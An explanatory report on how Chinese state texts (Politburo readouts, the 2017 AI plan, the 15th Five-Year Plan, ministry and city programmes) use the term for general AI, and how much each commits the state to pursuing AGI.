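# Official Chinese statements on artificial general intelligence and national technology goals

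## Who speaks for the Chinese state, and how much each kind of text commits it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. China's national plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a phrase that can mean AGI, and foreign observers disagree about how much it commits the country to. Some of the disagreement comes from reading every Chinese text as a statement by one government. A Politburo summary, a ministry rule, a newspaper column and a professor's draft law carry very different weight. In the annotated *China x AI Reference list*, Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) urge caution with any claim that "China does X", because the party-state is made up of bodies and people with their own plans.

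### Four terms

American definitions of AGI usually compare the system with a human mind, as the writer Johanna Costigan points out in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", where "general" refers to the range of uses.

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people in nearly all cognitive work, which is a higher bar than AGI. The two terms often come up together because some researchers expect that a system able to do AI research as well as people would soon help build a better one.

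A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data, usually text, images and code, and that others adapt to many uses. The models behind chatbots such as DeepSeek's are foundation models. Chinese officials mostly call them "large models".

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system may be competent and still pursue the wrong aims. Safety is a broader term that also covers accidents and deliberate misuse.

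### From the Politburo down

The Chinese Communist Party outranks the government, and its top body is the Politburo, some two dozen leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping. The Politburo meets in private, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes an official summary, called a readout, usually within a day. The April 2023 readout that mentions AGI comes from an ordinary meeting, where the leaders review the economy or approve documents.

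At a study session, an expert gives a lecture and Xi makes closing remarks. According to an anonymous analyst in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Party functionaries choose the lecturer and revise the text with him. One professor who spoke in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and a two-hour meeting can have up to three dress rehearsals. The lecturer is there to present what Xi already expects, so a session usually settles and publicises a view and seldom launches a policy. Outsiders can still learn something from the choice of topic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the translator's note to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) that sessions have taken place about every six weeks under Xi, yet none between October 2018 and April 2025 dealt with AI.

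Officials follow a readout, which no court enforces, because the Party checks that they do. Wang (2025) describes how in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Lower Party committees must hold regular study sessions of their own, inspectors examine provincial members on what they have studied, and Party regulations require new policy documents to agree with the leadership's determinations, including Xi's speeches. Lower-level documents then repeat the leadership's wording. ChinaTalk gives the example of a 2021 ministry document on blockchain that quoted a 2019 Politburo study session.

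More bodies work on the five-year plan than on any other text here. The Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns them into a detailed outline, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, approves the outline. For the 15th plan, covering 2026 to 2030, the Party set up a drafting group headed by Xi in January 2025. According to the Henan provincial government's *Key things to know about formulation of recommendations* (2025), the Central Committee asked for opinions inside and outside the Party that same month, and six research teams went to the provinces after the group's first meeting in February. The Central Committee adopted the recommendations in October 2025. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* describes them as a long list of often unrelated priorities. The NPC approved the outline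 on 12 March 2026 but had little room to change it, because, as the American law firm WilmerHale's *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026) notes, the senior Party leadership largely settles the parameters beforehand.

On the same day, the NPC passed a National Development Planning Law, and Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026) reported that it gives the plans legal backing. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) explained that the draft made the Party's recommendations the legal basis of the State Council's work. How much more binding this makes the plan is debatable. According to China Policy's *How consequential is China's new Planning Law?*, Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, sees a rigid hierarchy that subordinates every local and sector plan to the national one. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society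 argues that five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago, and the CSET translator Ben Murphy finds that the 15th has many aspirations but few specifics. These views can both be right, because a province may have to conform to the national plan, but conforming takes very little where the plan only encourages people to explore something. Numerical targets, named projects and budget lines are far more binding than a mention.

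The premier delivers the government work report to the NPC each March, and it covers only the coming year. In 2026, AGI appeared in the five-year plan but not in the work report. Costigan takes such an omission to mean that the aim is a long-term interest rather than a pressing task.

The documents the State Council issues in its own name come next. Its plans cover a field over many years; the 2017 AI plan looked ahead to 2030. Its "Opinions", despite their English name, are directives that ministries and provinces must carry out. The State Council publishes these texts in full, which makes them easier to assess than a readout. They can also shape higher-level documents. The 15th Five-Year Plan builds on the AI Plus Opinions, which the State Council issued the summer before.

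Ministry documents rank lower still but often affect companies more. China has no general AI law, and the rules that bind AI developers come from ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Ministries also influence government purchasing. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale mentions a Ministry of Finance proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when government buyers compare bids.

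Provinces and cities write their own plans, partly to please the centre and partly to attract industry, but they do not always do what the centre would like. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing in the DigiChina forum, says local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without regard to demand or power supply. She says the 15th plan now tries to bring that construction back under central coordination. So a city's plan for AGI commits only the city, and shows at most that the centre tolerates the aim. In English, "Beijing" can mean either the national government or the municipality, which has had its own push for general AI.

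### Newspapers and think tanks

State media publish the decisions of all these bodies, but also much that does not reflect any official decision. Wang ranks editorials as the most authoritative pieces in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, followed by articles signed "commentator". Both carry views that the Central Committee has approved. General articles rank below them. Writing teams also publish under pen names, such as "Ren Zhongping" for especially authoritative pieces aimed at general readers and "Zhong Sheng" for commentary on foreign affairs, which is often alarmed in tone. Xinhua, which answers to the State Council, focuses more on government work and *People's Daily* more on Party doctrine, though each reprints the other's articles.

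It is harder to judge how far an official's signed article commits the state. Wang's example is Qu Qingshan, who headed the Party's history research office in 2015, when he published an account of Xi's "Chinese Dream" slogan under his own name in *Beijing Daily*, a municipal paper. His post made the article worth reading, and his view may well have matched that of the top leaders. But the article had no institutional byline and did not appear in the central paper, so it was one influential man's interpretation. Wang warns that these rankings are only tendencies.

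Think tanks cannot commit the state to anything. They influence policy through internal reports, which Party and state institutions commission and the public does not see. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), belongs to the industry ministry and evaluates AI models. Leaders occasionally adopt a scholar's phrase. Wang thinks it very likely that Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" grew out of air force research, since theorists there had written of a "world-class air force" some years earlier. Far more phrases are surely never adopted. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues note that two groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted a comprehensive AI law, and that neither draft is official.

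### Why analysts follow set phrases

The Party calls the fixed wordings in which it states its judgements *tifa*. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, describes them in its introduction *Watchwords* (2012) as signposts that the leadership uses deliberately and that come and go between Party congresses. Officials may not paraphrase them, because the Party regards a different wording as a different judgement. In 2013, for example, the leadership changed one word in its description of the market's role in allocating resources, from "fundamental" to "decisive", and officials understood this as a new line on how far the state should interfere.

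Leaders argue over official wording internally and publish it once they at least appear to agree. Lower officials then repeat it word for word, a practice known as *biaotai*, or declaring one's position. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* records that within about a week of the April 2025 study session on AI, Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong had called special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions, and Zhejiang's Party secretary had promised a new computing system and faster progress on "AI+", the national programme to spread AI through the economy.

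Officials risk nothing by this sort of repetition, so it is weak evidence that action will follow. Silence or a rival wording can be more informative. Deng Xiaoping's circle declared in 1978 that "peace and development" were the theme of the times, in place of Mao's "war and revolution", but the phrase did not appear in a Party congress report until 1987 because leaders still disagreed.

Counting words is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Wang notes that "security" appears 91 times in the 2022 Party congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, but rejects the inference that security had overtaken policy areas with fewer mentions. The Party's own *Study Times* published the same criticism in 2012. The caution also applies to AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th plan, up from six in the 14th, but he considers it a stronger sign of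 its priority that AI now has its own action plan.

### What a readout leaves out

Readouts are good evidence of the Party's agreed line but much weaker evidence of what a leader thinks. The summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session gives Xi's remarks in a few paragraphs, each introduced by a formula such as "Xi Jinping stressed", without showing which words are his. It covers the Politburo's discussion in half a sentence. It names the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, and mentions that he made suggestions, but does not describe them.

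In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, specialists drew different conclusions from the summary. Helen Toner of CSET was struck that it mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and took this as a sign that the leadership did not want to emphasise them, at least to an outside audience. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the dangers of the most advanced systems. When a topic is missing from the summary, the public record does not show whether nobody raised it or the editors cut it.

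Translations can also differ on what an official said. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the same forum that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from an international statement on AI safety. The ChinaTalk analyst replied that the Chinese word is "international", not "global", that Xinhua's English report had mistranslated it, and that the passage was about the benefits of AI for poorer countries. CSET's translation also uses "international".

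A full speech removes some of these doubts because the reader can see the order of the argument and what the speaker leaves out. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026) is the complete text of his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, which Xinhua issued that afternoon. It includes numerical promises, such as 5,000 training places for developing countries, and its omissions can be attributed to Xi, or at least to his speechwriters. However, he was speaking as state president to a foreign audience, so the speech is best read as evidence of what he wants other governments to hear. The nearest equivalent for the Party is *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee* (Xi, 2025), his address to the Central Committee on the new five-year plan, which he called "an important means by which our Party governs the country".

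### The main texts

| Text | Date | Issuer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | State Council | National government plan |
| Readout of Politburo meeting | April 2023 | Politburo, through Xinhua | Top Party body; summary only |
| Readout of study session on AI | 25 April 2025 | Politburo, through Xinhua | Top Party body; summary of Xi's remarks |
| AI Plus Opinions | August 2025 | State Council | Directive to ministries and provinces |
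| Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan | 12 March 2026 | State Council draft, approved by the NPC | National plan, above local and sector plans |
| Speech at the World AI Conference | 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping, as state president | Leader's speech; full text |

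## What the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence means

Part of the disagreement over China's intentions is about the meaning of the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, mean "general", "universal" or "for general use", and Chinese writers also apply them to tools and technical standards.

On the stronger reading, the term means AGI in the usual American sense of human-level AI. On the weaker reading, it means general-purpose AI that can take on many kinds of task, as opposed to 专用人工智能 (*zhuanyong rengong zhineng*), "specialised AI", which is built for a single job such as recognising faces. A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts letters already meets the weaker description. So an official who called for more 通用人工智能 in 2023 may have meant either products already on the market or human-level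 AI, which nobody had built.

In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the research centre GovAI, Fynn Heide gives three English versions of the term that translators choose between depending on context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". English readers usually take the first two in the stronger sense and the third in the weaker, although the Chinese is the same in each case.

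### Neighbouring terms

| Chinese | Literal English | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | general (or general-purpose) AI | Disputed: human-level AI, or AI for many tasks |
| 专用人工智能 | specialised AI | AI for one task |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | AI with human-like or human-level intelligence |
| 超级人工智能 | super AI | AI that far surpasses people |
| 通用大模型 | general large model | A large model for use in many fields |
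| 行业专用大模型 | industry-specific large model | A large model adapted to one industry |

The philosopher John Searle introduced the English phrase "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Many later writers dropped the question of minds and used the phrase for AI that performs at a human level. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, seems to have meant something like this when he wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was in a transitional phase from "weak" to "strong". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI, quotes him on the Believer's side.

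The Chinese term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能, is much clearer than the term for AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, uses it for a stage after AGI in which systems surpass people and improve themselves. English versions of official texts can still mislead. In the English version of the 2017 AI plan, "super intelligent computing support environments" refers to computing power, since the phrase appears next to supercomputing centres in a list of platforms to build.

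In the term "general large model," 通用 means that the model has a wide range of uses, unlike a model adapted to a field such as steelmaking or medicine. Officials can ask for more general large models without taking a position on whether machines will match people.

### How scientists use the term

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, reject the idea that 通用人工智能 means something weaker than "AGI". In an interview with Mercy Kuo, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they said Pei Wang proposed the term as the Chinese name for the same concept. Wang was a colleague of Ben Goertzel, the researcher usually credited with popularising "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, literally "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and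 Chang add that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

This is good evidence that the Chinese term can mean AGI, and that among AI scientists it often does. It is weaker evidence of what the Politburo meant, because officials may use a term differently from its inventor years later. Authors who add "(AGI)" after the Chinese term also remove the ambiguity, which the drafters of the 2017 research item and the 2023 readout did not do.

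The English wording of CSET's translations does little to establish what 通用人工智能 means. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and their colleagues, translates the term as "General Purpose AI" but treats it throughout as AGI. Another CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, defines general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills.

At least one state-backed body uses the term in the stronger sense. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, has 通用人工智能 in its name. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, its task is basic research on "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. The Chinese state therefore does not always use the term to mean "general-purpose",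 and its meaning in a particular document has to be determined from that document.

### The research item in the 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 AI plan contains a box of eight fields of basic theory. The first is "big data intelligence", and among its topics is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", although he himself thinks that official texts usually mean something closer to general-purpose AI. Jamestown has "general artificial intelligence" in place of "AGI". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which appeared less than two weeks after the plan, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". (The second "data" looks like a slip, since 数学模型 means "mathematical models".)

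The same translators also use "common" in the box's entry on swarm intelligence, in the phrase "common swarm intelligence computing paradigms and models", where it can only mean usable across many cases. The Chinese grammar allows a similar reading of the disputed item, because 通用 could modify either "artificial intelligence" or "mathematical models". The drafters may have wanted a theory of general AI or general theories of AI. In the second case, the phrase does not name a type of AI.

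The item came up again in a forum thread on the 15th Five-Year Plan, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. One participant pointed out that 通用人工智能 had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and linked to an article whose title says the 2017 plan did not have "a goal of building AGI". The participant summarised the article as arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation, and added that even the English phrase does not by itself imply a system better than people at everything. The claim in the article's title rests on several premises, which are easier to judge separately.

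One premise is that the plan's goals are its stated objectives. Its strategic objectives, set out in steps for 2020, 2025 and 2030, do not name general AI. The 2030 objectives include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. If general AI counted as a goal because the list of breakthroughs ends with "other areas" and because China could hardly be the world's main AI innovation centre without leading in general AI too, then any branch of AI would count as a goal of the plan.

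The title's claim also depends on the research item being marginal. Chan finds only one mention of the term, made in passing. Jamestown gives it a far larger role, writing that the State Council's plan "defines" new-generation AI to include the theory of general AI and so makes it a core research target. But the item is one topic among several in one of eight fields, and the box contains no definition. Jamestown is also inconsistent, later claiming that AI policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name, although it had already quoted a phrase from the 2017 plan that contains those characters.

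The research is also on models and theories, and a government can fund the mathematics of something without undertaking to build it. The best counterargument comes from elsewhere in the plan, which gives priority to basic research that may change the whole approach to AI. The plan calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", and for hybrid intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The last phrase is the closest these passages come to a human-level ambition, but it belongs to a programme on combining people and machines, so the system being compared with humans is not an independent artificial mind. "Generalization" is a technical term for how well a system performs on data outside its training set, and even a narrow image classifier can generalise well.

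The remaining premise, the translation, is the weakest. Scientists probably helped compile the list of basic research topics, and they often use the term to mean AGI in their writing. But the title's claim holds without this premise, because even if the item refers to AGI, it is still a research topic outside the objectives.

This also counts against CSET's claim that China announced its intent to create AGI in the 2017 plan. CSET writes that the plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI and to a "first-mover advantage". In DigiChina's translation, that phrase refers to the development of AI as a whole. The plan shows an interest in theory that may bear on AGI, but it doesn't show an intent to build AGI.

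### The Politburo readout of April 2023

Heide reports that the late April 2023 readout was the first from a Politburo meeting to promote 通用人工智能. The clause reads 要重视通用人工智能发展, "importance should be attached to the development of general AI". The same sentence calls for an environment that favours innovation and for attention to preventing risks.

The sentence could mean either "attach importance to the development of general-purpose AI" or "attach importance to the development of AGI". Both make sense a few months after ChatGPT became famous, and the sentence contains no definition, date or comparison with people that would settle the question. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic suggests that the leaders were mostly thinking of large language models. The Believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so a meeting at this level would surely have touched on human-level AI.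 The meeting was held in private, so neither claim can be checked.

Later documents show how lower officials understood the line. Within weeks, the Beijing municipal government issued measures on general AI and a partnership plan for the industry. Heide describes subsidised computing power, shared training data and support for teams building large models. Chan finds that the city's use of the term hardly differs from ordinary discussion of AI, which supports the weaker reading.

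The city also wanted to support research on alternative approaches to general AI, under the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径. Jamestown translates this as "exploring new paths toward AGI", but the Chinese has no equivalent of "toward" and could equally mean new paths *for* general AI. Still, the measures mention embodied systems, which act through a physical body, and brain-inspired ones, so the city's officials do not seem to have thought general AI was limited to large models. Heide also noticed an interest in "intent alignment", which means making a model do what its user intends.

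The industry ministry also made general AI a focus of a funding round. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the projects aimed at data centres with only 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, far fewer than in American clusters, and that the ministry grouped general AI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The small scale shows that the ministry was not planning a crash programme. The grouping is harder to interpret, but the ministry would have had less reason to list general AI with immature technologies if it had used the term only for existing chatbots.

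State newspapers also explained the term. *Economic Daily*, which covers economic policy for the Party, quoted the Politburo's line and, in Heide's translation, defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Only universality concerns range of use, so the definition requires more than a versatile product, but it does not use human ability as a benchmark.

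### The *People's Daily* explainer

The argument for the weaker reading of the readout relies mostly on an article that *People's Daily* ran a couple of months later. Its title, 重视通用人工智能发展, repeats the Politburo's words except for the opening "should", which marks it as an explanation of the decision. According to Chan, the article clarified that the Politburo had meant "general AI" as opposed to "specialised AI", and ChinaTalk's Skeptic uses it the same way.

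The passage Chan quotes does begin with that contrast. The writer divides AI into specialised and general, and explains that specialised AI can only complete particular tasks with a particular set of algorithms. But this helps Chan less than it seems to, because English-language introductions to AGI also begin by contrasting it with "narrow" AI, so a writer with either meaning in mind could have written that sentence.

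The next sentence is hard to reconcile with the weaker reading: 通用人工智能又称强人工智能,能像人一样举一反三、触类旁通. In plain English, general AI, "also called strong AI", can draw inferences from one case to others as a person does. The idiom 举一反三 means to learn one thing and infer several more from it, and 触类旁通 means to grasp one matter and so understand others like it. Chan quotes the sentence in full but does not discuss the phrase "strong AI". A writer who only wanted to say that one product can do many jobs would not have needed that phrase or the comparison with a person.

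The comparison still falls short of the usual definition of AGI, because "like a person" (像人一样) describes how a system learns. A child can learn one thing and infer three others without matching adults at most intellectual work, and so could a machine. Only the equation with strong AI suggests human-level ability, and the writer does not develop that point.

The example that follows is closer to the technology of 2023, when models that handled several types of data were already appearing. The writer explains that general AI can take in and combine text, images and speech, and that when it meets a new task it can quickly "think of" (想到) related experience and solve the problem creatively. The quotation marks around "think of" are the writer's own, which suggests some caution about describing a machine in these terms. According to ChinaTalk, the writer also placed general AI in its "early stages".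 This may mean that early forms of it already existed or that work towards it had only begun, and the two support different readings.

The explainer's meaning falls between the two readings. It describes AI that can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks, as people do, probably with large models as its first form. ChinaTalk's Skeptic is right that the explainer was not about AI that could "outthink humans", but he goes too far in reducing it to systems that can do multiple tasks. Other evidence supports Chan's broader conclusion that Beijing shows little sign of racing to AGI, but the explainer does not show that the leadership had rejected the stronger meaning.

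The article also cannot establish what the Politburo meant. ChinaTalk calls it an op-ed, and Wang ranks general articles low among *People's Daily* pieces. Its title comes from the Politburo, but the readout doesn't define the term, so equating it with strong AI may be the writer's own interpretation.

### When a general large model becomes AGI

In June 2025 the industry ministry held a meeting to study Xi's latest instructions on AI. The readout includes an order to officials, 统筹布局通用大模型和行业专用大模型, which Jamestown correctly translates as "coordinate the layout of general large models and industry-specific large models". The other orders Jamestown quotes concern smarter manufacturing, support for promising AI companies, open-source communities and tools for detecting AI-generated fakes.

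Jamestown concludes from this that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy", but nothing it quotes from the readout supports that. The word 通用 ("general") stands before "large model", and the drafters pair it with models for particular industries, so it can only refer to range of use. If it meant AGI, officials would be arranging the supply of AGI alongside models for individual industries, as though both were on sale. In June 2025 a Chinese factory could buy access to a general large model, but no ministry claimed that it could buy AGI.

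The mistake also affects Jamestown's larger findings. Its summary states that AGI "is now written into China's operating system for modernization" and cites the June meeting and the AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 as evidence. According to Chan, the Opinions do not directly mention AGI. Jamestown calls their contents "AGI-adjacent" and describes them as a benchmark for "applied AGI", but the terms it quotes are foundation models, AI agents and 智能原生企业 (literally "intelligence-native enterprises"), meaning companies built around AI from the start. Jamestown adds that such companies have operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", although 通用 does not appear in the Chinese phrase.

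Jamestown has better evidence elsewhere, in the Beijing institute and in city programmes that do use 通用人工智能. But the step from local programmes to a national goal most needs proof, and the evidence for that step uses a different term. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can catch this kind of error by asking which noun "general" describes in the original, and whether the drafters contrasted it with something industry-specific.

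### Xinhua's English version of the Five-Year Plan

The clause on general AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan is 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), published on 5 March while the plan was still a draft, reported that China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The forum thread translates the clause as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

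Xinhua's choice does show that the state news agency was willing to tell foreign readers that AGI was in the draft plan. Foreign readers who say that China's plan mentions AGI are therefore repeating an official outlet's translation.

Xinhua's English translation is much weaker evidence of what the drafters meant. The legislature approved the Chinese text, and a news agency's translation does not determine its meaning. "Artificial general intelligence" is also the standard English equivalent, so a translator working quickly would probably choose it whichever meaning the drafters intended. "General-purpose AI" would have been more informative, because someone would have had to depart from the usual term on purpose. Xinhua's English has also been unreliable before, as with the "global public good" in Xi's April 2025 remarks.

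The plan's Chinese wording makes the stronger reading more plausible here than for the 2023 readout. The plan first encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then uses a separate verb for exploring paths for general AI. By 2026 officials also routinely called the versatile models that companies were already selling 通用大模型, as the ministry's readout of the previous June shows. The drafters could have used that name if they had meant those models, so they probably meant something further off. But they did not describe what the paths should lead to, and 发展路径 ("development paths") can also mean ways of developing a technology that already exists.

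## Whether AGI is a goal of the Chinese state

The best evidence that AGI is a national goal is a twelve-character clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*): 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The clause is in chapter 12 of 62, on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It is the second half of the third sentence in a five-sentence section on models and algorithms, and follows multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. The section also calls for faster breakthroughs in the basic theory and core technologies of AI, and covers large models and their uses and a system for evaluating what models can do.

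The clause on general AI was already in the draft that the National People's Congress (NPC) received, *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026), and its wording did not change in the final text. The drafters made small changes elsewhere, such as adding a line about tolerating failure in basic research.

### How strong a verb "explore" is

Chinese planners show how much they want something partly through the verbs they use for it. The same plan uses much stronger verbs for other technologies than for AGI.

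| Subject | Wording in the plan | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and others | Take "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" (取得决定性突破) | 8 |
| Quantum technology, fusion, embodied AI and others | Make them "new sources of economic growth" (成为新的经济增长点) | 5 |
| Use of AI in industry | "Seize the commanding heights" (抢占制高点) | 13 |
| Very large AI computing clusters | Assess the case for building them (论证建设) | 12 |
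| General AI | "Explore development paths" (探索发展路径) | 12 |

MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) linked the "extraordinary measures" to AI and quantum technology. In the outline, the phrase appears in a sentence that lists chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, followed by "and other key fields", which could include AI. The drafters use similar language about AI by name in chapter 11, but there they are discussing opening university courses.

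The plan's list of "future industries" includes quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and embodied AI. General AI is not on the list, although it shares a sentence with embodied AI in chapter 12. The plan's quantum tasks are also fairly concrete. The Quantum Insider's *China’s New Five-Year Plan Specifically Targets Quantum Leadership And AI Expansion* mentions scalable quantum computers and a communication network linking satellites and ground stations. An inspector could check in 2030 whether the network exists, but could not do the same for the "paths" the plan mentions for general AI.

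The verb "explore" is common in the outline, usually for things officials want tried but do not promise will happen. Examples include new forms of regulation for emerging industries, computing facilities outside China, and spring and autumn school holidays. In the box on the AI Plus programme, the draft uses "accelerate the exploration" for AI-driven methods of scientific research. The clause on general AI does not include "accelerate", and the box does not mention general AI.

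A weak verb may simply be realistic, since planners can hardly set a production target for something nobody knows how to build. But that explains only part of the difference, because the drafters describe fusion as a future source of growth even though nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant. A better reason for the weak verb is that experts disagree about what would count as AGI, while everyone knows what a working fusion plant would do.

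General AI is also missing from the text of chapter 3, which sets the plan's main goals, as is any other mention of AI. The chapter does include a target for research and development spending, which is to grow by more than 7% a year on average. AI clearly matters to the planners anyway, so the omission is little evidence of how they view general AI in particular, but it does mean that AGI is not one of the plan's headline goals.

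### Whether the plan was the first national text to mention AGI

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda*, published on 6 March 2026 while the plan was still a draft, called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, a national document that shaped policy for years and contains the same term, 通用人工智能. Trivium's claim could still hold if the 2017 plan meant something weaker than AGI, possibly general mathematical models, and the 2026 plan meant AGI, but neither plan defines the term.

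The April 2023 Politburo readout is weaker evidence against Trivium's claim. The Politburo outranks the bodies that issued both plans, but its readout does not set out a policy in detail. The claim is easier to defend if it is about five-year plans, or about general AI as a policy area in its own right, since the 2017 mention was one topic in a box of research fields.

The table covers the main national texts. The sources are Jamestown for the term's absence in 2018, Chan for the two 2025 texts, and Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, for the work report.

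| Text | Date | Does 通用人工智能 appear? | As what |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | Yes, once | Research topic |
| Politburo study session on AI | October 2018 | No | Absent |
| Politburo meeting | April 2023 | Yes | Thing to value |
| Politburo study session on AI | April 2025 | No | Absent |
| AI Plus Opinions | August 2025 | No | Absent |
| Government work report | March 2026 | No | Absent |
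| Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Yes | Path to explore |

The table shows that the term "general AI" has appeared irregularly in national documents, whereas Jamestown describes a steady movement from an implicit objective to an explicit policy goal. The Politburo told officials to value general AI in 2023, but the term was absent from the two most important AI texts of 2025 and appeared in only one of the two March 2026 documents. Officials normally repeat a formula everywhere once the Party has settled on it, but they have not done this with "general AI" at the national level. The leadership may not have agreed on how important general AI is, or may not think it needs a fixed wording yet.

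Costigan's interpretation fits this record well. She thinks Beijing acknowledges general AI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers but does not stake the country's future on its arrival. She also points out that companies use such signals to judge how far they can go. The head of DeepSeek may say publicly that he wants to build AGI, but official policy steers companies toward upgrading industry, using scarce computing power efficiently and following the rules.

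### Local programmes

Cities and provinces have used the term far more freely. Beijing's measures of May 2023 are the best-known example, and Jamestown calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Besides supporting model developers, the city planned to manage computing power across several cloud providers, build platforms for evaluating general AI, and develop operating systems and compilers for large models. It named government services, medicine, finance and autonomous driving as uses. The measures were part of a wider city plan to become a globally influential AI centre by 2025.

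The list of uses counts against Jamestown's argument, because a city that expected a machine as capable as a person would have had more to plan for than better medical software and self-driving cars. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the "Believer" points out that local governments, including those of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, are also interested in brain-inspired AI and models that reason about cause and effect. The "Skeptic" replies that the programmes' details still emphasise health care, public services and city management. This is fair, but companies did not need brain-inspired AI or causal reasoning to sell chatbots in 2023, so some local officials, or the scientists advising them, were probably thinking further ahead.

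As part of its Three-Year Action Plan for General AI Innovation and Development (2023–2025), Anhui province held a national competition in the city of Wuhu with the China Computer Federation, a professional association. More than 300 project teams took part. According to Jamestown, winners could get financing and publicity, and some could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in Anhui. Inner Mongolia held a similar competition for more than 120 companies in December 2023 in Ulanqab, a city that has attracted data centres from Apple and Huawei. These look like ordinary Chinese investment promotion. Local governments were competing for companies in a field that the Politburo had just told them to value, and holding a "general AI" competition was a cheap way to attract them.

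Shanghai's April 2025 notice was more specific about the technology, inviting work on a new generation of general AI and dividing the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Jamestown translates its title as a notice on "Challenge and Leadership" work. This is probably a version of *jiebang guashuai*, a funding method in which officials publish a problem and put whoever offers to solve it in charge. The five subfields cover much more than large language models, and general AI seems to mean a research frontier here.

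Jamestown also considers the timing important, because the Politburo held its study session on AI in the same month. It concludes that the Party now regarded breakthroughs in AGI as attainable. But Jamestown dates the notice to 21 April, and the session took place on 25 April, so Shanghai was not carrying out what Xi said there. The readout of the session does not mention general AI, although Shanghai had already used the term.

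Provinces have also been writing their own five-year plans for 2026 to 2030, which have to conform to the national one. A province that copies the clause about exploring general AI is mostly showing obedience. Adding money, a deadline or a named laboratory would be more informative, though the reason could still be local. Chongqing, for instance, already has an Institute for General AI, one of several such bodies that Chan lists, so it would have reason to mention the subject whatever Beijing wrote.

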